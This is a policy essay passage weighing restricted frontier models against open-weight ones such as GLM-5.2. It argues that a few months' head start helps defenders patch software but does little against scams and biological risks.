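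The security researcher Joshua Saxe would put less effort into keeping the best models from attackers, and argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the debate needs to move beyond that aim. The title makes a reasonable point, since GLM-5.2 was weaker than Mythos but anyone could download it. Restricting access to Mythos is still useful, though, because defenders can repair software faster and also benefit from a few extra months to do it.

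### Dangers that nobody can patch

The argument for a head start works best for software, because a flaw can be fixed completely and the fix is very easy to copy. Other dangers have no such fix. Saxe expects criminals to use open-weight models to run long romance and investment scams with very little human supervision, and no update will stop people from trusting a convincing stranger. Banks can delay suspicious payments and families can warn one another, but these protections spread slowly and never reach everyone.

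Biological weapons are the most serious example. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions biological and cyber abilities among the risks once someone removes a model's guardrails. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

Better vaccines, disease monitoring and air filtration would help, but they take years to develop and install. With the ten-year time constant in the table, a four-month delay gives time to protect 3% of people, and an eight-month delay 6%. AISI's estimates don't apply here, because it tested only cyber skills and said its results can't be extended to other abilities. A few months without a disaster are still worth having, but a company that expects its model to be dangerous in this way can't count on the rest of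 the world being ready when an open-weight model catches up.
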